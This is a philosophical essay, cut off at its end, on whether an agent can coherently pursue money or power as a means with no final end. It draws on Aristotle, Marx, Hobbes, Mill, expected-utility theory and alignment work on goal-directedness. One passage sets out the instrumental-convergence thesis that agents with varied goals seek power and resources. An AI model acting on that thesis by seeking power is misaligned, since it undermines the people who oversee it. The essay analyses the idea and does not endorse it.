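# Pursuing money or power without a final end: can such an agent be coherent?

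## Means, ends and three senses of coherence

Money, political power and spare computing capacity are useful for almost anything, and people mostly want them as means to other ends. On this ordinary view, a means is appealing because of the ends it serves. This leaves open the odd possibility that an agent could keep collecting something as a means without having any end for it to serve.

Suppose a trader says she wants money only for what it can buy. She also says there is nothing she wants to spend it on, whether for herself, her children or a charity, and she doesn't expect that to change. Yet she keeps working as hard as ever to make more. Something seems wrong with her, but it is hard to say what.

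### Means and ends

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call it a "terminal goal". An instrumental good is something an agent wants only because it helps bring about something else.

The alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You want chocolate, the supermarket has some, and you need the car to get there, so you put the keys in your pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, and you take the keys out again. On his account, instrumental values depend strictly on the consequences the agent expects. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would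 fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish for her to live doesn't depend on any further consequence in that way.

A general-purpose means is an instrumental good that is useful for very many ends, as money is and car keys are not. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes power and resources as generic instruments of this kind and traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. They argued that agents with very different final ends would seek the same general-purpose means, a thesis now known as instrumental convergence. The trader's case depends on this generality, because money can seem useful even when nobody can name a use for it. Someone who hoarded car keys "as a means", with nowhere to drive, would just seem confused.

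Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two distinctions that philosophers had long conflated. The distinction between final and instrumental value concerns whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value concerns whether a thing has its value in itself or gets it from something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be worth having for its own sake, even though it owes that worth entirely to its history. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, adds the example of a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, and so neither for its own sake nor as a tool. She concludes that to value a thing instrumentally is to value it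 for its effects.

Korsgaard observes that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. A person could value money in the same way, wanting it for itself but losing interest if it could no longer buy things.

### Four agents with one bank statement

At least four kinds of agent could have the same bank statement as the trader. A saver with a purpose acquires money for an end she can name, such as a boat. A saver with purposes to come has no particular end in mind but expects to have one later. A lover of money values having money as a final end. If the trader is telling the truth, she is the fourth kind, a pure accumulator, who maximises a general-purpose means as a means but has no final end and expects none.

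She might simply like trading. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a way to check. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of her action if some other action would have been just as good for her had it guaranteed the same outcome. If staying in bed would be just as good for the trader as trading, provided her balance was guaranteed to grow just as fast, then she was trading only to increase her balance.

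That still leaves four agents who are after the balance, and watching them trade won't do much to tell them apart. The difficulty turns up in much smaller choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) begins with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may be eating them for her health, and the choice looks the same. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proved a general result of this kind. They score an agent by how well one can predict its behaviour on the hypothesis that it is optimising a given outcome. Suppose its actions affect a distant outcome only by way of an intermediate one. Then the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. While the saver's trades can bring the boat closer only through her account, her trading fits a love of money at least as well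 as it fits a love of sailing. (Once she starts visiting boatyards, the condition fails.)

A better test is to tell each agent that the currency will be worthless tomorrow. It is too late to spend or exchange any of it, but each agent can still increase the balance on a trading screen. The saver with a purpose stops. So does the saver who expects to have purposes later, since this currency won't buy whatever she turns out to want. The lover of money may go on, because she wanted a growing balance. But if she loved money on condition that it could buy things, as with the luxurious instruments, she stops as promptly as the savers do. So stopping doesn't prove that she valued money only as a means.

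Experimenters use similar reasoning when they devalue a reward and watch whether an animal still works for it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formalize this test in *Discovering Agents*. Their example is a mouse that must step left or right on ice to reach some cheese, and that slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the ice sent it the wrong way more than half the time, a mouse that knew this would aim for the opposite side. But if the mouse's position no longer affected whether it ate, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only for the cheese. If an agent keeps adjusting to a variable even after all that variable's effects are cut off, Kenton and colleagues count the variable as something the agent cares about for its own sake.

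The method's results depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the boat, the saver's balance has no effects left to cut, so the method wrongly classifies her as valuing money for its own sake. The method also recognises a decision only by finding something that the decision-maker values for its own sake. If the pure accumulator stops trading when she hears the news, and she values nothing else, the method finds no decision-maker.

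It is hard to see why the news should make her stop. She wants money as a means, and from tomorrow it will be a means to nothing, which seems like a reason to stop. But even yesterday it was not a means to anything she wanted, so she loses only the power to buy things she had no wish to buy.

Either answer makes her resemble a different kind of agent. If she carries on, she behaves exactly like someone who loves money. If she stops, she is responding to usefulness as such, so perhaps she values spending power for its own sake, or perhaps she expects to want something later, whatever she tells her friends. The description "as a means, but for no end" doesn't settle which she would do, so anyone who thinks such an agent is possible has to add something to it.

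### Three things "coherent" can mean

Calling the trader incoherent could mean at least three things: that her choices contradict one another, that she isn't really directed at a goal, or that her pursuit makes no sense. An agent can be incoherent in one of these senses and not the others.

Consistency of choice means that the agent's preferences form an ordering and do not contradict one another. A tenant lacks it if she prefers flat A to flat B for the light, B to C for the rent, and C to A for the location. Suppose she starts in A and will pay $100 for any swap she likes. She pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A, and has lost $300. This need not happen to the trader, who prefers a larger balance to a smaller one, because balances are already ordered by size.

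If an agent's preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them. The function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival gets 1 and her death gets 0. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, so giving the drug scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and her brother gives it. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every number or adding ten to each wouldn't change any choice.

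When payoffs arrive at different times, modellers often use a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a payoff of 100 counts as 90 if it comes in a year and as 81 if it comes in two. The factor describes how much delay matters to the agent but doesn't specify what the payoffs are.

In Yudkowsky's simple model, the utility function covers only terminal values, so penicillin gets no number of its own and matters only through the probabilities. He regards instrumental value as a planning shortcut that a sensible planner drops wherever it stops working, and he warns against treating means as if they mattered independently of their ends. The model allows only two ways to score the pure accumulator's balances. If larger balances get larger numbers, money is one of her terminal values and she is a lover of money. If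 balances get no number and she has no other end, every outcome scores the same, and a week of trading is worth no more than a week in bed. This is a difficulty for the pure accumulator, but not a proof that she is incoherent, since the model has no place for anyone's means except in the probabilities.

Goal-directedness is separate from consistency. An agent is goal-directed when it selects actions for their effect on some outcome and would change them if that effect changed. Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set another price if its customers responded differently. The rock is the right size to block a pipe, but would not adapt to a wider one. A thermostat can be consistent without being goal-directed. It always switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off above. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the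 thermostat would still follow that rule and make a cold room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. The tenant, by contrast, is goal-directed in every move but inconsistent. She pursues each flat competently and would change her mind about C if the nearby station closed, but her preferences are circular.

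Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure on which a mouse choosing between two directions scores 0.69 if it always heads for the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it picks at random.

Not everyone accepts that there is a fact here to measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, so a further standard is needed to pick out the meaningful cases. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their reasons is that similar goals are hard to tell apart. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Likewise, the trader might be after a large balance or the spending power it gives her. The worthless-currency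 test can separate those two goals, but it can't tell whether she wants a large balance or, say, a larger one than her colleague's. So saying that she is directed at money always seems to mean that she is directed at money rather than at the alternatives someone thought to check.

Intelligibility, finally, means that there is an answer to the question of what the agent sees in what she pursues. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that a person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", even if he is wrong about it. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, explains how such an answer differs from naming a further goal. A man standing in line at an amusement park says he is getting tickets, which he wants so that he can ride the roller coaster. Asked why he wants to ride it, he says it's fun. Fun is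 what is good about the ride, not a further goal that the ride is a step towards, so that line of questioning ends there. Anscombe allows that people sometimes do things for no particular reason, but she argues that this can't be their answer all the time, and the trader can hardly give it for a whole career.

An agent can be coherent in the other two senses but not in this one. Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, by Smithies and Weiss, adds that he enters a room if he believes there are radios in it, but stays out if he believes they are wired to explosives. He is therefore goal-directed, and his preferences could be perfectly consistent. Yet Quinn held that the state does not make turning on a radio "sensible", and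 Smithies and Weiss agree. They argue that he has no reason to turn one on because he never feels attracted to the prospect of it playing. They also deny that he desires it. Philosophers who define desire by its role in producing action would disagree, and would presumably say that the trader desires money, whether or not she can say what is good about it. The tenant with the three flats, by contrast, can say what she sees in every move. Each of her pursuits is intelligible, although together they are silly.

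Anscombe's requirement is disputed. Oderberg (2015) defends it in *All for the Good* but reports disagreement over whether, if true, it belongs to the concept of agency, to metaphysics, or to the facts of human nature. If it is only a fact about human beings, it implies nothing about a firm or a machine that accumulates resources.

### No finishing point, or no purpose

The trader will also admit that no sum would be enough for her. The English word "end" can mean a finishing point or a purpose, and purpose is the sense that matters here. Her pursuit is open-ended because it has no finishing point, but it may still have a purpose. Aristotle, who argued that means need a final end, also had views about limits, and the two ideas are easy to confuse.

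Learning shows why having no finishing point should be distinguished from having no final end. Nobody finishes learning, but plenty of people want knowledge for its own sake. William Frankena's list of things that philosophers have thought good in themselves, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes both knowledge and power, so even a general-purpose means can be somebody's final end. Quinn's man, by contrast, finishes each task as soon as the radio comes on but has no purpose in any of them.

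## Whether means need a final end and a limit

Two of Aristotle's arguments seem to count against the trader. The first is that if people wanted everything only for the sake of something else, their wanting would be pointless. The second is that an end settles how much of a means is enough, so people who pursue wealth without limit have lost sight of the ends it should serve. Only the first applies to a trader who retires contentedly on her first million with nothing to spend it on, while at most the second applies to a philanthropist who can never raise enough money for hospitals.

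### The regress argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that some crafts serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves strategy. He then supposes that we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of it. He also supposes that we don't desire everything merely as a means to something else, since the series would then never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". If both are true, he argues, the end we desire for its own sake must be the chief good, and knowing it will help us to live, as a target helps an archer.

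The part about infinity makes an argument of its own:

1. Whatever we choose, we choose either for its own sake or for the sake of something else.
2. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on for ever.
3. If the series went on for ever, our desire would be empty.
4. Our desire is not empty.
5. So we choose at least one thing for its own sake.

Aristotle doesn't state the fourth step, but he needs it, and the trader might not grant it in her own case.

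Even if the argument works, it shows only that there is at least one final end, not that there is exactly one. A woman may save up for a piano because she loves playing, and catch a train because she misses her brother. Both chains of means end, but in different places. It is doubtful that Aristotle mistakenly infers a single final end, because his sentence starts with "if". He may be saying only that *if* there is one end for which we want everything else, it is the chief good. In that case he hasn't yet shown that there is such an end. This matters little for the trader, since one small final end would be enough to stop her being a pure accumulator, and she says she doesn't have even that.

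The second step has a gap, because choosing everything for the sake of something else doesn't require an infinite series. Suppose a man eats only to have the strength to work, works only to earn money, and earns money only to eat. He chooses each thing for the sake of another, but there are only three of them. The trader could describe a smaller circle, in which she trades to get money and wants the money to trade with. One can repair the step by saying that the series never reaches anything wanted for its own sake, which is true of both circles and endless chains. But then the third step must show that desire is empty in a circle too.

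Is it? Each question about the man gets a true and informative answer. He works in order to earn, and he really would stop if the wages stopped. What he can't explain is why he goes round at all. If he gave up eating, working and earning together, he would lose three things whose only use to him was to keep the other two going. (He would also die, and presumably he would mind that, in which case the circle had a final end all along.)

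Some philosophers, such as Paul Taylor (1961), have defended the endless chain. Taylor saw nothing inconsistent in a world where the value of each thing depends on the value of the next, without end. Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness*, quotes his description of its inhabitants as "practical people" who know how to get things done but have no reason to get one thing done rather than another. Conee objects that these people only *judge* things to be good as means, which doesn't make the things good. That is a fair objection about value, but Aristotle's sentence is about desire. Taylor's picture is still instructive about desire because the trader resembles his practical people, with one advantage. Money comes in amounts, so she can always rank her options by which brings in more, while they have no such way to choose between bridges, drains and committees.

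A defender of the endless chain can also say that once every link has an explanation, there is nothing left to explain. Aristotle would presumably answer that we still don't know why the agent pursues any of it. In *Ethics* I.2 he calls such desire empty, but he gives no further argument to a reader who disagrees.

The trader's chain may be neither circular nor endless. It may simply stop at money, although she doesn't want money for its own sake. The first step of the argument rules this out, since wanting a thing for the sake of something else requires a something else. Saying that money "would be useful for anything" doesn't name an end, though it sounds a bit like it does. A voucher that every shop accepts is no use to someone who wants nothing from any shop. The saver passes the first step because she expects to have purposes later, even if she can't yet say what they are. The trader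 expects none, so she would have to want money neither for its own sake nor for the sake of something else, and Aristotle doesn't recognise such a way of wanting.

### Beardsley and the first cause

Modern philosophers more often apply the regress argument to goodness than to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and their pleasure is perhaps just good in itself. If one thing gets its goodness from another, and that from a third, there must be something that doesn't get its goodness from anything else.

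Monroe Beardsley, in "Intrinsic Value" (1965), treated the argument that means need a final end as a relative of proofs that the world must have a first cause. In his sketch of the argument, which Conee quotes, a useful thing gets its value from whatever it is useful for. If that thing also gets its value from something else, the same question arises again, and in the end "something must possess value in itself, or nothing can get any value". Beardsley replied that this can't be a purely formal proof, because there is no contradiction in saying that some things are valuable as means and denying that anything is valuable in itself. Conee is unimpressed by this reply, and it does look weak, since many obvious truths don't follow from definitions alone. Conee's example is that red is a colour.

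Beardsley had a better reply to a second version of the argument, which says that we know some things are valuable as means, and that we couldn't know this without knowing what is valuable in itself. His counterexample is good health. People have seen in a great many situations that health didn't get in the way of what they were doing, and that when they lacked it, they ran into difficulties and were less able to solve them. They could learn from this that health is valuable as a means without first knowing what is valuable in itself.

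Conee accepts Beardsley's observations but says they show only that health is an effective means to things people seek, whether or not those things are any good. He points out that consulting an expert on painless suicide could also be effective in that sense. This sense is the relevant one for the trader, since money, like health, is useful for nearly everything, and we can know that without a theory of final ends. But all of Beardsley's evidence comes from people who had pursuits that illness could interrupt. Without pursuits, there is nothing for health to help with, so his example doesn't give the trader a use for her money.

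Conee complicates this with the example of the Dutch boy who plugged the dike. The boy did something valuable even if nothing good in itself ever came of it, because he prevented a catastrophe. So a means can have value even if nothing is good in itself, as long as something is bad. Likewise, a final end can be to avoid something bad. If the trader piles up money only so that she never goes hungry again, avoiding hunger is her final end, and it is a reasonable one.

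Conee thinks a first-cause argument does succeed once prevention is set aside. In this argument, an event is worthwhile if it is good on balance after discounting anything it prevents. Suppose nothing in a world is good in itself, and consider the list of all worthwhile events that something else helped to cause. Any means in that world must get its value from events on the list, so no means can be worth more than the whole list. If an event on the list gets value from an effect, that effect is also on the list, and adding up both would count the same value twice. Each event therefore adds only the value it has in itself, which is at best zero, so neither the list nor any means has positive value.

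Accountants do something similar when they consolidate the accounts of a group of companies. If company A owns only shares in company B, B owns only shares in C, and so on, the consolidated accounts show no assets, however large the assets on each company's own balance sheet. This reasoning is weaker if the line of companies is endless, because each set of books still balances when A is worth a million if B is, and B is worth a million if C is. Likewise, an equation in which a thing's value comes only from its later value can balance at zero or at a million. Someone who believes in Taylor's world will insist on keeping the books separate. Conee's accounting seems right to most of us, since we would suspect fraud in such a group of companies, but it is an extra assumption that logic doesn't require.

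The proof is also about value. If it is sound, the trader's money has no value as a means to anything good, but she could still want it, because people can want things that have no value.

### How much is enough

The other argument starts with Aristotle's claim in the *Politics* that one can wear a shoe or exchange it, but that only wearing is its proper use. In his account, exchange was harmless at first. Households with too much wine and too little corn swapped one for the other and stopped when they had enough. As they came to depend on goods from further away, they adopted metal, which was easier to carry, and then stamped it to save the trouble of weighing. Coin made retail trade possible, and traders soon learned where the greatest profits were.

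Aristotle distinguishes two arts of getting wealth. The natural one is part of running a household and supplies food and other useful things. The household's needs limit it, since riches on this view are a set of tools, and no craft needs tools unlimited in number or size. The unnatural one seeks coin through exchange and has no limit. The story of Midas shows the mistake in treating coin as wealth, since he had any amount of gold and still faced starvation.

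This rests on a general principle. Aristotle says that doctors seek health without limit, and other arts pursue their ends in the same way, but the means are limited, "for the end is always the limit". For example, a carpenter needs only one or two hammers to build a table.

The principle works well for a household, which can have enough to eat, but less well for the doctor. If she wants as much health as possible for as many people as possible, she can always use another ward and the money to build it. An unlimited end can require unlimited means, so someone who never stops acquiring means may still be pursuing her end.

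The principle also leaves open what happens when there is no end. If the table fixes how many hammers the carpenter needs, then when he isn't making anything, it is surely better to say that he needs none than that there is no limit to how many he needs. Without an end, the trader's first pound is as useless to her as her millionth, so it is more accurate to say that she never needed money than that she has more than enough.

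Aristotle avoids this difficulty because the people he criticises do have ends, whether money itself, survival or bodily pleasure. Both kinds of wealth-getting use the same property, he says, but in one case "accumulation is the end", while in the other there is a further end. People confuse the two because they look alike, and some conclude that the purpose of running a household is to increase its money, or at least not to lose any. He traces this to their being "intent upon living only, and not upon living well". Because their desires are unlimited, they want unlimited means of satisfying them. Others do aim at a good life but think it consists in bodily pleasures, which seem to cost money. If they can't pay for enough of these through trade, they use courage or medicine to make money.

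### Marx's two circuits

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, credits Aristotle with the distinction and restates it as two sequences of exchange. In the first, which he writes C–M–C, someone sells a commodity for money and uses the money to buy another commodity. For example, a peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. The sequence is complete once he has exchanged one useful thing for another. If he later sells more corn, he starts a new sequence.

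The second sequence, M–C–M, begins and ends with money. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it again. If he sold it for £100, he would have gone to a lot of trouble and taken a risk just to get back what he had, and Marx remarks that a miser's plan of keeping his £100 would be simpler. Exchanging the corn for the clothes makes sense even at equal value because they differ in kind, but one sum of money differs from another only in size. The merchant's circuit therefore has a point only if he gets back more than he put in, say £110. Its full form is M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment.

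Marx then explains why the merchant doesn't stop. The £110 is another limited sum, "in exactly the same condition and fitness" to expand as the £100 was. If he spends it, it is no longer capital, and if he locks it up, it earns nothing more. So he has the same inducement to buy and sell again. At the same rate of profit, £110 becomes £121 and then £133.10, and after ten rounds he has £259 but has had no more use out of his money than on the first day.

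In this sequence the merchant treats every sum as a means. He advances £100 for the sake of £110, which he will advance for the sake of £121. That is the endless chain from the regress argument, now with a price at every link, and it shows how someone could truthfully say on any given day that he wanted his money only for what it would bring. But it would bring only more money. Marx accordingly calls the circulation of money as capital "an end in itself". He says the capitalist's aim is neither useful things nor the profit on any one deal, but the never-ending process of making profits. The miser is "a capitalist gone mad" and the capitalist a rational miser, because both want endless growth and only one of them knows how to get it. On Marx's description both are lovers of money, or more exactly of its growth. (The sociologist Georg Simmel later explained how money could turn into an ultimate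 purpose in people's minds.)

The claim about inducement needs qualification. The second £3 matters less to the peasant than the first because he already has the clothes. The merchant's hundredth round is as attractive as his first only because he compares neither with anything he could buy. Marx keeps the merchant's desire constant by leaving out everything that would weaken it. Without the love of growth as well, it isn't clear why the merchant should make even one round.

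Marx answers that a person takes on the aim along with the role. The expansion of value drives the circuit, and it becomes the owner's aim only "in so far as" he functions as a capitalist. When he buys a coat for his daughter, he is acting outside that role, with a different aim.

### Where the missing limit comes from

Interpreters disagree about whether Aristotle was already making Marx's point. Meikle (1996), in *Aristotle on Business*, thinks he was. W. D. Ross had objected that people could want unlimited wealth before anyone invented money, so Aristotle should have blamed greed. Meikle replies that this is too obvious for Aristotle to have missed, and that Aristotle is discussing an activity whose form includes no stopping point, not greed. People who take part in it will behave greedily whatever their temperament, and many have little choice, since they have to earn a living.

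Meikle's most useful example is a doctor who practises medicine for money. At best she cares a great deal about health and very little about fees. At worst she cares mostly about fees, though she still can't ignore health altogether, because patients wouldn't pay. In between, she pursues both ends, and she won't always do what she would have done for health alone. Meikle argues that, unless people mint money, they can only make it by doing something else, and that doing this other activity for money changes it.

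Fermani (2016), in *La χρηματιστική nella Politica di Aristotele*, locates the difference in the person's attitude instead. In natural acquisition, practical wisdom manages the desire for wealth and directs it to a further end. In unnatural acquisition, the desire has become its own end and does not respond to practical wisdom. Passages in Aristotle support both Fermani and Meikle, since he blames unlimited desire and also says that the existence of this kind of wealth-getting suggested the idea that wealth has no limit. If Meikle is right, one could tell from the form of the trader's trades that her pursuit has no limit, whereas on Fermani's account one would have to know what she wants.

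DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, raises a problem for telling from trades alone which of Marx's circuits someone is following. A person might resell goods at a profit to feed his household, which Aristotle doesn't condemn. DesRoches suggests that this person only appears to be following the second circuit. Over the long run, his trading has the structure of the first, because it ends in useful things. So a year of buying and selling may belong to either circuit, depending on what happens to the money afterwards.

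DesRoches argues that Aristotle's limit on wealth is the amount a good human life requires, and that it applies to everyone capable of such a life, whatever they choose to do with their wealth. The economic historian S. Todd Lowry had tied the limit to a person's use of money, so that it applies as long as she wants money only to buy things she will use. DesRoches thinks this makes the limit far too easy to escape. He also goes further than Meikle in arguing that nobody could flourish while devoting their life to making money, because such a person has mistaken pleasure for the good life, has a vice of excess, and risks losing friendship and independence. He allows that Meikle may have thought this too obvious to mention. On this reading, a saver who wants money for a ninth boat has a definite purpose but still exceeds the limit, so her fault is having a bad end rather than no end.

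Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, is stricter still about what counts as wealth. Possessions are only potentially wealth, and they become wealth while someone uses them in excellent activity. Money is therefore two steps away from anything valuable, since one must first exchange it for something useful and then use that thing well. The trader never exchanges her money for anything useful, so it never becomes wealth, however much she accumulates.

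Meikle reads Aristotle as worried about money invading the whole of ethical and political life. Thakkar thinks Aristotle failed to carry that worry through. According to Thakkar, Aristotle should have described a malfunctioning society whose rulers direct every activity towards accumulation, but he didn't because he thought of a political community as an arrangement of offices. If Thakkar is right, the limit argument applies to cities as much as to households, and a city can accumulate for a very long time without anyone in it having to explain the purpose.

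### Hobbes on security

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defines a person's power as his present means of getting some future good. Power is thus a general-purpose means by definition. One might expect him to think that people want it for the sake of some final good, but in the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners* he denies that there is any "utmost aim" or "greatest good" of the kind described by the old moral philosophers. Happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to another, and getting the first is only the way to the next. (John Dewey would later make much of the idea that ends serve as means in their turn.)

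Hobbes's view is a reply to the claim that there is a single chief good, but it hardly answers the first half of the regress argument, that some things must be wanted for their own sake. The people he describes want fame, ease, sensual pleasure and admiration. They may want these things one after another and never finish, but they can still want each for its own sake while the desire lasts.

Hobbes's reply to the limit argument is more damaging. He attributes to all mankind a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death", but says greed isn't always the cause. A man may be content with moderate power and still need more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping what he has. Suppose two farmers want only to sleep safely, and each is safe only if he has at least one more guard than the other. Either could fully achieve this modest end, but they can't both have more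 guards than the other, so they keep hiring. The end still makes guards worth having, as Aristotle said, but it doesn't fix how many each farmer needs, because that depends on how many his neighbour has.

A few ambitious people are also enough to start this. Hobbes says that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would gladly live "within modest bounds", but they can't survive for long on defence alone, so they have to expand too. The two groups look much the same from outside. Aristotle thought the householder who is determined not to lose any money was confused, but that householder may just face more dangerous neighbours than Aristotle had in mind.

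Hobbes describes two sorts of people who keep seeking power, and neither is a pure accumulator, because both have final ends. The conqueror loves power, or at least contemplating it. The reluctant expander wants to stay alive. Hobbes says that when people become enemies, their end is principally their own conservation and sometimes only their delight. Under a state strong enough to keep everyone safe, we could tell the two apart, because the reluctant expander should stop collecting guards and the conqueror would continue unless stopped. Hobbes's kings also keep seeking more once their power is secure, but they seek fame or pleasure, which suggests that power was never all they wanted.

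Security by itself wouldn't give the trader an end. Hobbes says that people want to "assure forever the way of" their future desires, but she claims to have no future desires to secure. If she is guarding her money only in case someone takes it, she still has to say why losing it would matter. I suspect Hobbes would not believe her, because he holds that someone whose desires are at an end can no more live than someone whose senses have stopped. On that view, she will soon want something, so she is wrong about herself and is really saving for future purposes. But that is a claim about living human beings, and it doesn't show that every agent must keep having desires.

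### Which kind of coherence is at stake

The regress argument calls into question whether the trader's pursuit of money is intelligible, because she can't say what the money is for unless she admits to wanting something for its own sake. It doesn't show that her choices are inconsistent. The man who eats to work and works to eat has circular reasons, but his preferences needn't be circular, and nobody could drain his savings as they could drain the savings of the tenant with the three flats. Nor does the argument show that the trader isn't goal-directed. Aristotle's archer needs a mark to aim at, and the trader's balance can serve as one even if nothing depends on hitting it.

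The limit argument doesn't threaten consistency either, since "more is better" ranks any two sums of money even though there is no largest sum. It threatens intelligibility only on the question of why an agent wants *more*, which the philanthropist and Hobbes's farmers can both answer. On DesRoches's reading, a person could be consistent, goal-directed and fully able to explain herself and still be living badly, so the argument isn't about coherence. Only Meikle's example of the doctor concerns goal-directedness. Her pursuit of fees is fully goal-directed, but she no longer practises medicine simply for the sake of health.

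## What the economic agent of rational choice theory maximises

Economists have their own model of someone who always wants more. In the nineteenth century this agent wanted wealth, but the modern version can want anything, provided its preferences are orderly, and it values money only for what money buys. The trader doesn't fit either version well.

### From wealth to anything at all

The classic description comes from an essay that John Stuart Mill first published in 1836 and later included in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. Mill says that political economy considers man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will obtain it. It ignores every other motive except the dislike of work and the wish to enjoy expensive things now, which it includes because they hold back the pursuit of wealth everywhere.

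Taken at face value, this being has a final end, since Mill treats wealth "as if it were the sole end". But by wealth he means useful or agreeable objects that take labour to get. Later in the essay he describes the same being as one who seeks the most "necessaries, conveniences, and luxuries" for the least work and self-denial. It would want things like bread and carriages, and would care about a bank balance only as a way to get them. Turning it into the trader would mean removing both its aversion to work and its taste for luxury. That would leave a person who works all day and never buys anything, whom Mill doesn't propose even as a fiction.

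He didn't believe in the ordinary version either. No political economist, he says, was "ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". The definition works like the geometer's line, which has length but no breadth. When several causes act together, Mill thinks we have to work out the effect of each one separately and then correct for the others, as astronomers did with the forces that move the planets. (He later argued that money can become part of a person's happiness, which is a claim about real people.)

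Later economists dropped the assumption that the agent seeks wealth, but kept the assumption that she is a competent judge of means. As Hausman (2023) notes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, mainstream economics portrays individuals as choosing rationally, and many of its generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to choose. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, sets out what the orthodox theory requires when outcomes are certain. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, her preferences must not form a cycle, and she must choose an option that she ranks highest. These requirements don't specify what she should want, so she may care about carriages, her sister's health, or how many radios are on.

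### What money is worth to an agent who doesn't want it

In the modern theory, money has only a derived utility, the utility of the best thing the agent can get with it. Suppose a woman has $20 for the evening. Dinner costs $18 and a film costs $12, so she can afford either but not both, and she prefers dinner. Her $20 is then worth as much to her as the dinner. If dinner goes up to $25, the same $20 is worth only as much to her as the film.

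Economists write this as

v(p, m) = the highest u(x) such that p · x ≤ m

where x is a bundle of goods, u(x) is its utility, p is the list of prices, p · x is what the bundle costs and m is the money she has. The goods can include next year's holiday or a gift to her nephew, so the formula also covers saving. (Deciding when to stop saving and spend is a further problem.)

At fixed prices, more money never lowers v, because whatever she could buy with $20 she can still buy with $30. This holds for every possible u, so it explains rather neatly why money is a general-purpose means. It also makes it tempting to think that everybody is after money. But the argument shows only that more money is *no worse*. If the trader is indifferent between all bundles, now and later, v is the same whether she has ten dollars or ten million, so her money has no derived utility at all. (Putting the balance itself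 into u would again make her a lover of money.)

### How cheap consistency is

So the theory can't say why the trader wants money, but it has no trouble declaring her consistent. The usual standard for choices under risk comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their conditions, in a common modern form, concern an agent choosing among gambles L, M and N:

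1. She can compare any two gambles, preferring one or being indifferent (completeness).
2. If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N (transitivity).
3. If she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M (continuity).
4. If she prefers L to M, she still prefers L when someone mixes both gambles, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble (independence).

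An agent who meets all four chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

An agent who ranks gambles by the average amount of money they pay meets the first two conditions, because each gamble gets one number and we can compare any two numbers without going in a circle. She also meets continuity. If L pays $100, M pays $60 and N pays nothing, then a 60% chance of L with a 40% chance of N averages $60, which is as good to her as M. To test independence, suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the gamble she chose or a third one, which is the same whether she chose L or M. The gap between L and M shrinks from $40 to $20, but she still prefers L. She therefore meets all four conditions, at least when every gamble has a finite average, and her utility function is the number of dollars.

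An agent who wanted to be as poor as possible would also pass the test, since the utility of each outcome could be the negative of its dollar amount. So would an agent who was indifferent between all gambles, since every outcome could have a utility of zero. The test is easy to pass, and passing it doesn't explain why the trader prefers the larger sum.

It also isn't obvious why the trader should care about passing. The usual argument is that inconsistent people lose money, as the tenant with the three flats did. Thoma argues that this can't show the tenant to be irrational if the only standard is her preferences between whole outcomes. The usual argument is persuasive because we assume that the tenant has more basic desires, which the payments frustrate. Even then, she could keep her circular preferences and avoid the loss by refusing one of the trades. Thoma concludes that the standard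 requirements bind only agents who also want their dispositions to choose to be stable. The trader finds it very easy to be consistent, but she has no use for the $300 she would lose if she were inconsistent and somebody exploited it.

### Consistent with what?

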